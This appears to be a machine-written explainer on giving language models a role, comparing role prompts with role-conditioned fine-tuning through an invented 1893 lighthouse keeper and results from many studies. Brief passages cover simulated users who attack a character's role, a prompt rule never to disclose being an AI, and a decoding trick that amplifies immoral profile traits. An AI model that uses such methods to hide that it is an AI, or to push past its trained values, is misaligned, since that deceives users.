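# Giving a language model a role: prompting with a description versus training on role-labelled data

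## What it means to give a language model a role

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots run on such models and normally answer as a polite, well-informed AI assistant. The same model can also answer as other characters, such as a detective from a novel, a tutor, a companion or the villain of a game. Giving a model a role means getting it to speak and act as a chosen character. The two main ways to do this are to put a description of the character before the conversation, which leaves the model unchanged, or to train the model further on examples of what the character says and does.

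A "character" is any person, creature or assistant that the model should speak as, together with its voice, knowledge, values and habits. Research papers often call this a "persona" or "role".

Work on this began with much smaller models. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona-Chat, a 2018 collection of about 10,000 dialogues that paid workers wrote while keeping to a few lines of biography, such as "I am not a social person". Developers trained models on such data mainly to make them stay consistent with those lines. Once ChatGPT arrived, a user could get a passable character just by telling the model to play one. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a British nobleman, but adds that such characters tend to break when the conversation runs long, the scene changes or the character has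 to make a decision. Other groups kept training models on larger sets of characters, with 4,000 in the Ditto project and over 17,700 from novels in CoSER. Role-play also became a mass-market product. Wang, Chen and Xiao cite a May 2025 industry report that gives Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, more than 25 million monthly users.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions* (the book is Nathan Lambert's textbook on how developers turn language models into chatbots):

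$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Everything to the right of the bar is earlier text. Prompting changes only this text, which changes the probabilities but not the weights.

A chat looks like an exchange of messages, but the model still receives a single string of tokens. A chat template, which is a small piece of formatting code, joins the messages into that string and adds special marker tokens to show whose each one is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company whose software many developers use to run open models, lists three labels. "System" marks directions on how the model should act and usually comes first; this text is the system prompt. "User" marks what the person typed, and "assistant" marks the model's replies.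 At the end the template opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty, so that the natural continuation is a reply. (Without that last marker, the model may carry on writing the user's message.)

A role prompt is a system prompt that describes a character and asks the model to play it. In an example from Hugging Face, the system prompt tells a small model to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model uses words like "Matey" and "me hearties" to explain that helicopters are flying machines and the answer is none. The pirate style comes from one sentence in the prompt, and the model would lose it if that sentence were deleted.

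### Why a model can be anyone, and is usually the assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction therefore requires some model of how people think. In one of their examples, a model continues a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, the colleague secretly wants the same job, feels torn, and finally writes a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of what each character wants and believes. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, who is distinct from the characters.

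A base model, which has only been pretrained, has no settled character. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers can turn a base model into a rough assistant by prompting alone. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Developers now also post-train the model, adjusting its weights until the replies in the assistant's turn are helpful and accurate across many dialogues. This is why a chat model shows the same helpful character, the default assistant, unless someone asks for another. Researchers have located this character on a map of characters in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers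 it computes.

Marks and colleagues say they don't know whether the comparison with an author accounts for everything an assistant does. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies AI risks, starts from a similar picture, but one commenter objects to it. The commenter argues that heavy training on tasks where the model acts and sees the results has given current models a central "I" that is no longer just one character among many, though they can still play the others. On either view, a chat model can take on a new character but has a strong habit of being the assistant. This habit can interfere with role-play. Chen and colleagues point to the case where the model plays the user's enemy, and any helpfulness makes the performance worse.

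### Marta Quill and the two routes

An invented character makes it easier to compare prompting with training. Marta Quill is a terse lighthouse keeper in 1893 who distrusts the telegraph. No model has been trained on text about her, so anything it gets right about her must come from a description, from examples, or from what it has learned about people like her.

Famous characters complicate this. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced characters' names with a placeholder and had three models play them from the profile alone. On a Chinese benchmark that marks replies from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for staying in character fell from 2.884 to 2.792. The drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash was not statistically significant, and the average for Llama 3.1 405B rose very slightly. The name therefore seems to have little effect, but removing it did little to hide who the characters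 were. In Peng and Chen's illustration, the profile no longer names Harry Potter but still names Ron and Hermione.

With prompting, the developer writes Marta's description into the system prompt and samples a reply:

$$\text{reply}\sim p_{\theta}(\text{reply}\mid\text{role description},\ \text{conversation})$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. With training, the developer collects role-labelled data, meaning examples in which each reply carries a mark of the character it comes from. Call the set of Marta's examples $D$. Training looks for new weights $\theta'$ that make her replies more probable:

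$$\theta'=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{(\text{conversation},\,\text{reply})\in D}\log p_{\theta}(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation})$$

After training, the model samples from $p_{\theta'}(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation})$. This distribution is no longer conditioned on the description, because the weights now encode Marta's character. Training one fixed character in this way, so that it appears without a role prompt, is called character training.

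Role-conditioned fine-tuning does both. The data hold many characters, and each example includes the description of whoever is speaking:

$$\theta'=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{(\text{role description},\,\text{conversation},\,\text{reply})\in D}\log p_{\theta}(\text{reply}\mid\text{role description},\ \text{conversation})$$

The characters in the training data don't have to include Marta. Training is meant to teach the model the general skill of turning a description into a character, so that her description, which still goes in the prompt, works better than it would have before training.

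### Ways of training

The training formulas above describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that makes example replies more probable. A person or another model must first write those replies. According to the RLHF Book, SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but usually counts only the tokens of the reply, so the model learns to write Marta's answers but not her visitors' questions.

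Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of replies to the same text $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gives the loss, which for a single pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two replies grows. Only the gap counts, and Lambert notes that in practice both replies can become less probable, the rejected one just more so. A model could learn from such pairs that Marta isn't chatty without getting much better at being Marta.

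In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. For role-play, the scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies. Training can then improve the model's portrayal of Marta only as far as the judge can recognise the improvement.

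Any of these can adjust every weight or just a few added ones. A LoRA adapter, from Hu and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021), leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, $W'=W+\gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and only $B$ and $A$ are trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 if their inner dimension is 8. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a single server can keep many adapters in memory, so one model could play Marta for one user and a pirate for the next. The company found that adapters matched full training on small and medium datasets and in RL, though its RL tests were all mathematics problems.

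### Voice, knowledge, values and decisions

The model playing a pirate could know what a helicopter was without failing at its role, because the prompt asked only for a pirate's style. The same knowledge would be a failure in the role of Marta. A role can specify at least four things, and a method may achieve some of them but not others.

Voice is how the character talks. Marta says "Fog. Stay off." where an assistant would write a paragraph. Knowledge is what she knows, and it has limits. She can discuss lamp oil and tides, but she must not know about the *Titanic*, which sank in 1912. Her values are what she cares about, such as keeping the light burning and trusting her own eyes over a telegram. Decisions are what she does when she has to choose. Suppose she receives a telegram during a storm telling her to put out the lamp. A model playing Marta might grumble about the telegraph in a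 perfect period voice and then comply at once, because the default assistant follows instructions.

Several research groups now make similar distinctions. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for characters in an interactive story, has separate criteria for knowledge boundaries (an ordinary farmer shouldn't explain advanced magic), speaking style, whether decisions trace back to a motive, and whether values hold steady unless the plot gives a reason to change. *Staying In Character* (2026) counts stating facts from outside the character's perspective as one kind of failure and expression that has gone flat as another. Its knowledge test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions, some of which the character should decline to answer. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025) separates style from personality and memory in the system itself, and rewrites the output into the character's manner of speech as a separate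 step. Wang and colleagues treat decisions as a separate problem from dialogue, citing LIFECHOICE, a dataset in which models choose what a novel's character would do at a key moment.

In Peng and Chen's tests, hiding the names affected some parts of the role more than others. GPT-4o's score for behaviour fell from 2.839 to 2.607 and its score for manner of speech from 3.024 to 2.938, while the drops in its three knowledge scores were not significant.

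The parts are also connected. Center on Long-Term Risk defines a persona loosely as a collection of correlated tendencies, and training on one tendency can bring out others. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that had learned to use archaic names for birds also stated outdated facts, such as that the United States has 38 states. This is partly good news for Marta, since a model that learns her vocabulary may also pick up much else from 1893. But the effect is imprecise, since the country had 44 states that year.

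### Unlike the examples

A method may work on the examples it was built on but fail on cases unlike them, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Those examples are the training data for a trained model and, in practice, the writer's test conversations for a role prompt.

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, make this precise for part of the problem. They split the model's input into the user's persona, the character and the dialogue so far, and define a shift as a large divergence between the training and test distributions of one of these. Their benchmark moves from users with English descriptions to users of five other linguistic and cultural backgrounds, from real characters to fictional ones, and from dialogues of four turns to dialogues of eight. The benchmark leaves out the scene,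 meaning the situation in which the character must speak or act, including its place, other people, task and format. Format has its own row in the table below because it can change while the rest of the scene stays the same.

| What is unfamiliar | The method's examples | The new case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character | well-documented real people | Marta Quill |
| User | adults writing in English | a child writing in Korean |
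| Scene | a visitor chatting in the lamp room | an inquest into a wreck, with a coroner and rival witnesses |
| Format | spoken replies | entries in the station's logbook |
| Length | four turns | two hundred turns |

Long dialogues have a further problem called persona drift, in which the model gradually moves away from the intended character. For example, Marta's answers grow longer and friendlier, and by the hundredth turn she is asking whether she can help with anything else.

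Researchers disagree about whether prompting or training works better. Peng and Chen chose prompting because, they write, fine-tuned role-players generalize poorly across roles and benchmarks. In *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training, Lambert says prompting for character "gets shockingly far, but not stable", and recommends training for a stable persona. They are probably talking about different rows of the table, since Peng and Chen need a model that can play a character it has never seen, while Lambert wants one character to last through every conversation.

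## Writing a role into the prompt

A role prompt can be one sentence, like the pirate's, but most developers write several short parts. Each part specifies something the model would otherwise guess or fill in with an assistant's habits. Here is a prompt for Marta. The prompt and all her replies in this section are illustrations, not model output.

> You are Marta Quill, keeper of a lighthouse. The year is 1893, and you have kept the light for nineteen years. Speak in one or two short sentences. Never offer help, thank anyone for asking or end on a question. You often say "I'll see it myself." You know lamps, oil, tides, weather and the ships that pass. You have never heard of anything after 1893. The light comes before everything, including orders. You never act on a telegram until you have checked it with your own eyes. It is night and a storm is rising. You are in the lamp room with a visitor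 you have not met. When a visitor asked if you were lonely, you said, "Gulls talk enough." When another told you to hurry, you said, "Tide won't." If someone calls you a machine, treat it as odd talk and carry on. If someone writes "end the role" or seems to be in real distress, stop being Marta and answer as an AI assistant.

Small changes to this text can alter the replies a good deal:

| Change to the prompt | The visitor's words | A plausible reply |
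| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "This telegram says to put out the lamp." | "Lamp stays lit. I'll see it myself." |
| Delete the paragraph on values | The same | "Orders, is it. Out she goes, then." |
| Replace the paragraph on speech with "You are terse and wary" | The same | "I'm wary of such messages. This light has guided sailors home for many years, and I'd want to be certain first. May I ask who sent it?" |
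| Delete the paragraph on knowledge | "Would you sail on the *Titanic*?" | "No. Ice took her." |

The second reply has the right voice and the wrong decision, and the third has it the other way round.

### What each part is for

The name and description indicate what sort of person is speaking, so the model can draw on what it learned about such people in pretraining. Without them, the model answers as its default assistant. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common ways to write this part, which combine three ways of assigning the role ("You are a...", "Think of a..." and a mock interview) with three ways of indicating who the person is, such as stating that she is a Hispanic woman or just calling her Ms. Garcia. A famous name can make the model draw on more knowledge than the writer wants. The prompt in *ACTOR* (2026), a project on predicting what a novel's character will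 do next, therefore tells the model to treat the supplied profile, memories and scene as the complete history and to ignore what it knows of the book.

On current evidence, the part of a prompt that describes how a character speaks works best as a set of checkable rules. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote eight customer characters for testing customer-service bots, each in two versions. One version used adjectives, a description and sample phrases. The other set a level for each habit of speech, such as hedging, asking questions or saying "um", and listed things the character must and must not do. The researchers then counted these habits in the conversations and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the characters rank in the intended order and 0 if there is no relation. With rules instead of adjectives, τ rose from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.24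 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5, but it was 0.02 either way for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So whether rules help depends on the model, and a stronger model isn't always easier to direct.

Part of the gain came from the list of musts and must-nots, which included rules against assistant habits. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the list from GPT-5 mini's prompt, τ fell from 0.62 to 0.49 on the conversations they compared, still far above the 0.18 for adjectives. This is why Marta's prompt forbids offers of help.

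The study also found that characters whose style consists mainly of leaving things out, like the "busy multitasker", still could not be told apart from the rest by their writing. Short replies provide less text to test, so the measurement may be partly at fault. A phrase of her own gives Marta something to be recognised by, but it may turn into a tic, because the models in the study followed their rates mechanically, for instance by putting "um" at the start of sentence after sentence.

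The part on knowledge needs to list what the character knows and specify where that knowledge ends. *Staying In Character* tests a system that labels each stored fact with the characters who are able to know it. Removing the labels but keeping the facts lowered accuracy on questions that a character should decline from 81.2% to 49.8%. That system does more than a prompt can, but the result suggests that a model given the facts often won't work out which characters could know them. Marta's prompt also specifies how to respond to questions beyond the character's knowledge. Otherwise the model may decline the right questions but sound out of character, by apologising that it has no information on the topic.

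Values are more useful when written as behaviour than as adjectives, since "stubborn" leaves open what Marta is stubborn about. The template in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), by Yipeng Wang, Ziwei Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, has a section that pairs a trigger, such as a keyword from the player, with a special reaction. Events from the character's past may be even more useful. *PersonaForge* (2026) removed parts of the prompt one at a time for 40 simulated users. Traits, flaws and behaviour settings could largely replace one another, but no other part could replace connected memories. This suggests that one line about a ship lost after a wrong telegram would help Marta's prompt more than five more words for "distrustful".

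A prompt can also ask the model to reason before it replies. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model work out what the other person wants, then how the character would feel about it, then what the character would try to achieve. This improved Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2% on the CoSER benchmark, which scores scenes between several characters. But on another benchmark the smaller Qwen2.5 14B fell from 3.77 to 3.68, so the extra steps seem to need a fairly capable model. Asking for reasons also helped in *Role-playing Prompt Framework* (Liu and Ni, 2024), which had GPT-4o answer questions as characters from *Journey to the West* under four different prompts and trained three small models on the answers. A GPT-4o judge ranked the models highest when the prompt had asked for reasons first,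 and ranked two of the three lowest when the prompt had relied on examples alone.

The scene describes where the character is, who is there and what is going on. Without it, the model has to invent a setting, and may invent a different one later. The acting prompt in *ANIMASK* (2026) has separate fields for the character's goal, present state, memories since the story began and companions, and it lets the character interact only with those companions. It also states that the character may hesitate, refuse or wait if that is what they would do, which is useful for an uncooperative character like Marta. The Kuaishou template adds the user's relationship to the character, so that the character uses a nickname for a friend and speaks formally to a stranger. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) reports that adding role, persona and scene details made a game character more consistent but lengthened the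 prompt.

The last part of the prompt covers attempts to get the model to leave the role. The system message in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tells the model never to step out of character or disclose that it is an AI. It also tells the model to describe only its own character's speech and actions, since it may otherwise start to write the visitor's side of the story too. An absolute ban on leaving the role suits an experiment, but Marta's prompt allows it because a person in distress needs help that an 1893 lighthouse keeper can't give. Such rules don't guarantee that the model will stay in character, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that prompted characters fade over long dialogues.

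### Where to put the examples

Marta's prompt lists her sample exchanges as text. A developer can also format them as earlier turns of the chat, with each visitor's question under the "user" marker and Marta's answer under the "assistant" marker. The real visitor's message comes after them, so the model continues a conversation in which every earlier assistant reply is in Marta's voice.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, compared a description alone with two ways of adding examples, as a list or as chat turns. They had GPT models answer questions about five Chinese characters, and a GPT-4 judge ranked the replies. The description alone came first in 9.3% of cases, the listed examples in 29.8% and the chat turns in 63.3%. (These add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because of ties.) Wang and colleagues suggest that the chat turns did better because chat training had made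 the models better at continuing a dialogue and worse at learning from a list. The test covered only single questions and used models that are now several generations old, and the judge came from the same family as the models it ranked.

For each question, this test used a search formula called BM25 to pick the five most relevant exchanges from the character's lines as examples. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A question about the telegraph would bring up what Marta has said about the telegraph, and the developer would not need to fit her whole script into the prompt. But because BM25 only matches words, it can miss a relevant line that is worded differently. "Do you get lonely out here?" shares no words with "Gulls talk enough", so BM25 might instead retrieve "Get out of here."

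Such bad matches can do harm, especially in small models. Wang and colleagues also trained two models of about 6 and 7 billion weights to play characters, either from a description alone or with retrieved lines added. They scored answers about the character's life by their word overlap with a reference answer. The smaller model scored 34.1 with the description alone and 25.3 with retrieved lines, and the larger scored 38.1 and 36.7. For GPT-4, adding the lines made almost no difference (23.4 and 23.6). The researchers suggest that film scripts give sparse and noisy examples, which distract small models, while large models are better at ignoring irrelevant material. For a small model, a few exchanges chosen by hand are probably safer than an automatic search.

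In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five recent open models on 211 characters, writing each profile once as labelled fields and once as continuous prose. In interviews, the two versions scored around 4.5 and differed by less than a tenth of a point. On CoSER, one model scored 2.49 points higher with fields, and another scored 1.54 points higher with prose. These results suggest indirectly that headings and bullet points don't matter much, at least in profiles as full as these (nearly 600 words). The researchers warn that the results might differ for sparse profiles.

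The position of an instruction seems to matter more. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked a Gemini model to play an English teacher and answer at a given level of difficulty on a six-level scale. With instructions and no examples, the mean squared error was 1.62, counting each level as one unit. Adding example conversations, each with an instruction before its last turn, lowered the error to 0.66 at best. Their own technique also inserts instructions before earlier turns, each giving the level that turn actually had, so that every past turn becomes an example of an instruction followed. This lowered the error to 0.54 with example conversations, and to 0.82 when only the current conversation was rewritten and no examples were given. This was a single task on one older model, and the technique needs software that can measure each turn, which is much easier for difficulty than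 for how much a line sounds like Marta. But the Kuaishou team also reports, from simulating users, that a temporary instruction just before a turn works better than a change to the original system prompt, because it is closer to the text the model is about to write.

Examples laid out as a conversation can also backfire. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes a coin-guessing game in which some older models did worse after one worked example and recovered only as they saw more. The models probably followed the course of that one example too closely. Similarly, if the only example in a prompt shows Marta talking about gulls, the model playing her might keep returning to gulls.

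Together, these results suggest putting checkable rules in the system prompt, including several varied exchanges as earlier turns, and adding a one-line reminder shortly before each reply. This combination is a guess based on separate experiments, so developers should test it on the model they are using.

### Characters who defy expectation

Marta is easy to play in one respect, since a lighthouse keeper who distrusts the telegraph is roughly what people would expect. If she also adores the new electric lamps, a model might well make her grumble about them too.

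Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, call such a stance incongruous. Let $B$ be a person's backstory, $q$ a question, and

$$p_{B,q}(r)=\Pr(\text{answer}=r\mid B,q)$$

the share of people with that backstory who give answer $r$. A stance is incongruous if this share is low and yet $r$ is what the person really thinks. In their example, a climate activist who supports strong emissions policy opposes phasing out coal, out of concern for a stable power grid. From an activist, the likely answer is yes. Unless the prompt states the exception clearly, and close enough to the question to count, the general pattern tends to win.

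The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Chu and colleagues built personas from a large US opinion survey and gave the backstories to three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. With prompting alone, the models picked the person's actual answer 27% to 29% of the time, while a method that also trains a compact representation of the persona reached 38% to 41%. On politics, all three prompted models scored 13.8%, which suggests they gave the same stock answers whatever the backstory. But these averages combine ordinary and incongruous personas, so they don't show that incongruity caused the errors. When Chu and colleagues separated the two groups for free-text replies, plain prompting did equally well on both. That test is also weak, because it counted words shared with a reference reply, so opposite answers such as "I support it" and "I oppose it" would score as similar.

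Traits can also clash. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined pairs of traits in two open models by changing the models' activations rather than their prompts. Some traits, such as being respectful or dependable, were already natural to a model, while others, such as being impolite, had to be induced. In 22 of 48 pairs of a natural and an unnatural trait, one trait dominated, and the result tended to stay close to the natural one. When neither trait was natural, 40 of 120 pairs interfered destructively. If prompts work in a similar way, a Marta who is described as both dependable and rude will be more dependable than rude. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) also reports that some models refused to play personas they treated as contradictory.

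The best evidence concerns characters who clash with the model's training. Jun and colleagues found that all five models they tested scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower on CoSER when playing immoral characters than when playing moral ones. Whether a character was famous or invented made little difference. To check that morality was the cause, they rewrote profiles to change a character's morality but keep its identity. Making a moral character immoral lowered its score by up to 22 points, and the reverse raised it by up to 3.5. The losses were greatest in goals and moral values, while traits such as extraversion held up.

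Preference training appears to make this worse. In one model family, the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 points before DPO to 7.6 after it. Fidelity to immoral profiles fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. Instructions to stay in character helped little. On Qwen3 8B, they raised the average score for immoral characters only from 18.9 to 19.7 and lowered the score for moral ones from 24.9 to 23.3.

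What did help was running the model on two prompts at once. One has the full profile, and the other has the same profile without its immoral fields. Each run gives a score to every possible next token, $z^{+}$ with the full profile and $z^{-}$ with the cleaned one, and the software combines them:

$$\tilde z=z^{+}+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word that scores 2 with the full profile and 1 without the immoral fields gets a final score of 3, while a word that scores 2 in both stays at 2. The method therefore amplifies what the immoral fields contribute. It raised Qwen3 8B's average to 22.6 for immoral characters and 27.1 for moral ones. It requires a second run for every token and access to the model's scores, which a user of an ordinary chat service doesn't have.

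### When the profile is just more text

Even a character without contradictions can come out bland. The formula for prompting conditions on both the role description and the conversation, without giving the description priority. Post-training teaches models to follow a system prompt, but the scene and the visitor's last message also make some replies likely. A storm and a lamp room are enough to suggest "The sea keeps her secrets," a line that would suit a fisherman or a ghost as well as it suits Marta.

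Xu and colleagues ran into this when they trained role-playing models with an LLM judge. The models kept producing stock gestures and lines that could belong to many characters, even as their scores went up. To find out which words depend on the profile, the researchers compute the model's probabilities for the next token with the profile ($p^{+}$) and without it ($p^{-}$), and compare how uncertain each is:

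$$s=H(p^{-})-H(p^{+}),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Suppose eight words are equally likely to open the reply without the profile, and Marta's profile narrows them to two. Then $s=\log 8-\log 2\approx 1.39$, and the profile clearly matters. A value near zero usually means the model would have written much the same thing for anyone. But the measure can miss a change in the answer, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If the profile changes a 90% chance of "Certainly" and a 10% chance of "No" into the reverse, the uncertainty stays the same and $s$ is zero, although Marta's most likely answer is now the opposite. A writer without access to these probabilities can run a rougher test by deleting the description, asking the same questions again and looking for lines that hardly change.

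Adding a profile can also make the model less likely to follow the developer's other instructions. *PersonaFactory* (2026) used 200 short conversations whose system prompt contained one rule that a program could check, such as a limit of three sentences. The model followed the rule in 86% of cases, but in only 58% when a section on style was added below the system prompt. Putting the system prompt last, as an explicit override, raised this only to 66%. A writer who adds ten lines about Marta's childhood should therefore check that the model still answers in two sentences.

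## Training a model to play any character it is given

A model may not follow the description in its prompt, and a developer who offers thousands of characters can't tune every prompt by hand to prevent this. Role-conditioned fine-tuning trains one model on many characters' lines, with each character's description in the input. It is meant to solve the problem for all characters at once, including those who aren't in the training data, such as Marta Quill.

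### Where the examples come from

Scripts and novels are an obvious source of training data because they contain a vast amount of dialogue already labelled with the speaker's name. But a line such as "Hand me that" means little without the action around it, and film characters don't ask each other to do typical chatbot tasks, such as summarising an article. When Wang and colleagues trained a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights on raw script conversations for RoleLLM, it averaged 8.1 on their test, against 16.9 for the untrained base model. A Chinese model's score fell from 40.3 to 17.9. These scores measure word overlap with reference replies, which average about 30 words, so a short line could score badly even if it suited the character. Still, the large falls in both languages suggest that raw scripts are poor training data for a chatbot.

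More recent projects clean the material first. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small role-playing model whose developers took dialogues from scripts and transcripts, scored them with a model that rates role-play, and kept roughly 80,000 from more than 1,000 characters. Each prompt, both in training and in use, also includes some of the character's earlier lines, so a user can add a character by uploading a small set of dialogues. (RoleLLM's small models did worse with retrieved lines, but those came from noisy scripts.) *CharacterCraft*, a Chinese project from 2025, has 21,392 samples. Its developers worried that people in novels don't talk the way users type, so they rewrote the lines each character responds to in more ordinary language. *CoSER* keeps the original dialogue of 771 books and adds the characters' experiences and unspoken thoughts.

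Instead of collecting lines, a developer can have a stronger model play the characters and save its replies. For the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, the Kuaishou team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 25 characters from the world of one novel while a smaller model played the users. The simulated users wrote in ten styles, with emoji, broken sentences and missing punctuation. Some also received a hidden instruction to change the subject, refuse to cooperate or attack the character's role. A model trained only on 15-turn dialogues got much worse after the tenth turn, so the team switched to a mix of dialogues with 5 to 25 turns. Data like these are cheap and resemble real chats, but the trained model can also pick up the stronger model's faults, such as playing a character a little too politely.

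A teacher model that only chats may never mention most of what a character knows. To cover that knowledge, Wang and colleagues split each character's profile into segments and had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers about each one. If Marta's profile mentions a ship lost after a wrong telegram, GPT-3.5 might write a question about that ship and Marta's answer. GPT-3.5 also rated whether each question was complete and factually sound, because without this step many questions made no sense on their own or were based on things that never happened.

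In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on scenes for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They gave GPT-3.5 a passage from the character's Wikipedia article and had it propose scenes that could have taken place. It then wrote each scene as a script, with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. For example, one sentence about Beethoven's harsh musical education became a scene with his father. This produced about 1,600 scenes per character. The main facts come from the article, but GPT-3.5 invented the details, and the training does not distinguish between them.

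Shao and colleagues also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character reacts with confusion. In their example, a model trained to play Beethoven without such scenes answers a request for Python code, while one trained with them responds as if it doesn't understand the question.

Protective scenes suit whole subjects that a character could never know, such as programming, but a secret that one character keeps from another in a single scene is harder to handle. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes that specify what each character can hear, see and understand. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, and the rate at which a model mentions the twin's fact measures how often it would guess such a fact by chance. Across 11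 open-weight models, characters used the content of speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of the models used the secret even though they could correctly state what the character perceived. The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character had observed. The study doesn't test protective scenes directly, but it suggests that if the coroner whispers something to his clerk, the developer should leave the whisper out of Marta's input instead of training the model to ignore it.

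The training data doesn't have to come from a stronger model. In the Ditto project, described in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote its own. The researchers took 3,902 characters from Wikipedia, showed the model two profiles at a time, and asked for questions that one character could answer and the other couldn't. The model then answered each question in character with the profile in view, which is little more than reading comprehension. Before training, the researchers deleted the profile and left only a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England," so the model had to learn to recall the facts from its own weights. This is useful for famous characters but might do harm for Marta, since it rewards stating details that are not in the prompt.

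In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on characters like Marta. They invented 20,000 characters, created 306,000 dialogue pairs, and compared two ways of writing the replies. In the first, a model rewrites an existing answer in the character's manner. In the second, the model writes a new answer from the question and the character's description. Rewriting keeps the answer's facts, but probably also keeps an assistant's idea of what a good answer contains. Writing a new answer lets the character refuse, misunderstand or change the subject.

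| Dataset | Characters | Size | Writer of the replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Character-LLM* | 9, mostly historical | about 14,000 scenes | GPT-3.5, from Wikipedia |
| RoleLLM | 100, from scripts | 168,093 samples | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Ditto | 3,902, from Wikipedia | 36,164 turns | the model being trained |
| *OpenCharacter* | 20,000, invented | 306,000 dialogue pairs | a Llama model of 70 billion weights |
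| *Index SLM Technical Report* | over 1,000, from scripts | about 80,000 dialogues | scriptwriters |

### One training record

Suppose a training set includes Ezra Pike, an invented ferryman. One of his records might look like this:

| Part of the record | Text | Counts towards the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | You are Ezra Pike, a cheerful ferryman. You call everyone "friend". | No |
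| Passenger's question | Is it safe to cross? | No |
| Ezra's reply | Safe enough, friend. | Yes |
| End of the reply | a special token that closes the turn | Yes |

The model reads these parts as one string, but the loss counts only the tokens of the reply. Let $c$ be the description, $x$ the conversation so far and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the tokens of the reply, including the closing token. The loss for all the records together is

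$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(c,x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid c,x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The inner sum adds up the negative log probabilities of one reply's tokens. Suppose the model gives "Safe" a probability of 0.05, "enough" 0.4 and "friend" 0.1. If we leave out punctuation and the closing token, Ezra's reply contributes about 3.0 + 0.9 + 2.3 = 6.2. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total. If the three probabilities rise to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the contribution falls to about 2.8.

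Most of the change to the model's weights comes from "Safe" and "friend", the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. The description makes "friend" much easier to predict, so using the description lowers the loss. Training therefore changes how the model uses descriptions, even though it never teaches the model to write them. The closing token matters for a character like Marta because the model learns from it to stop after four words.

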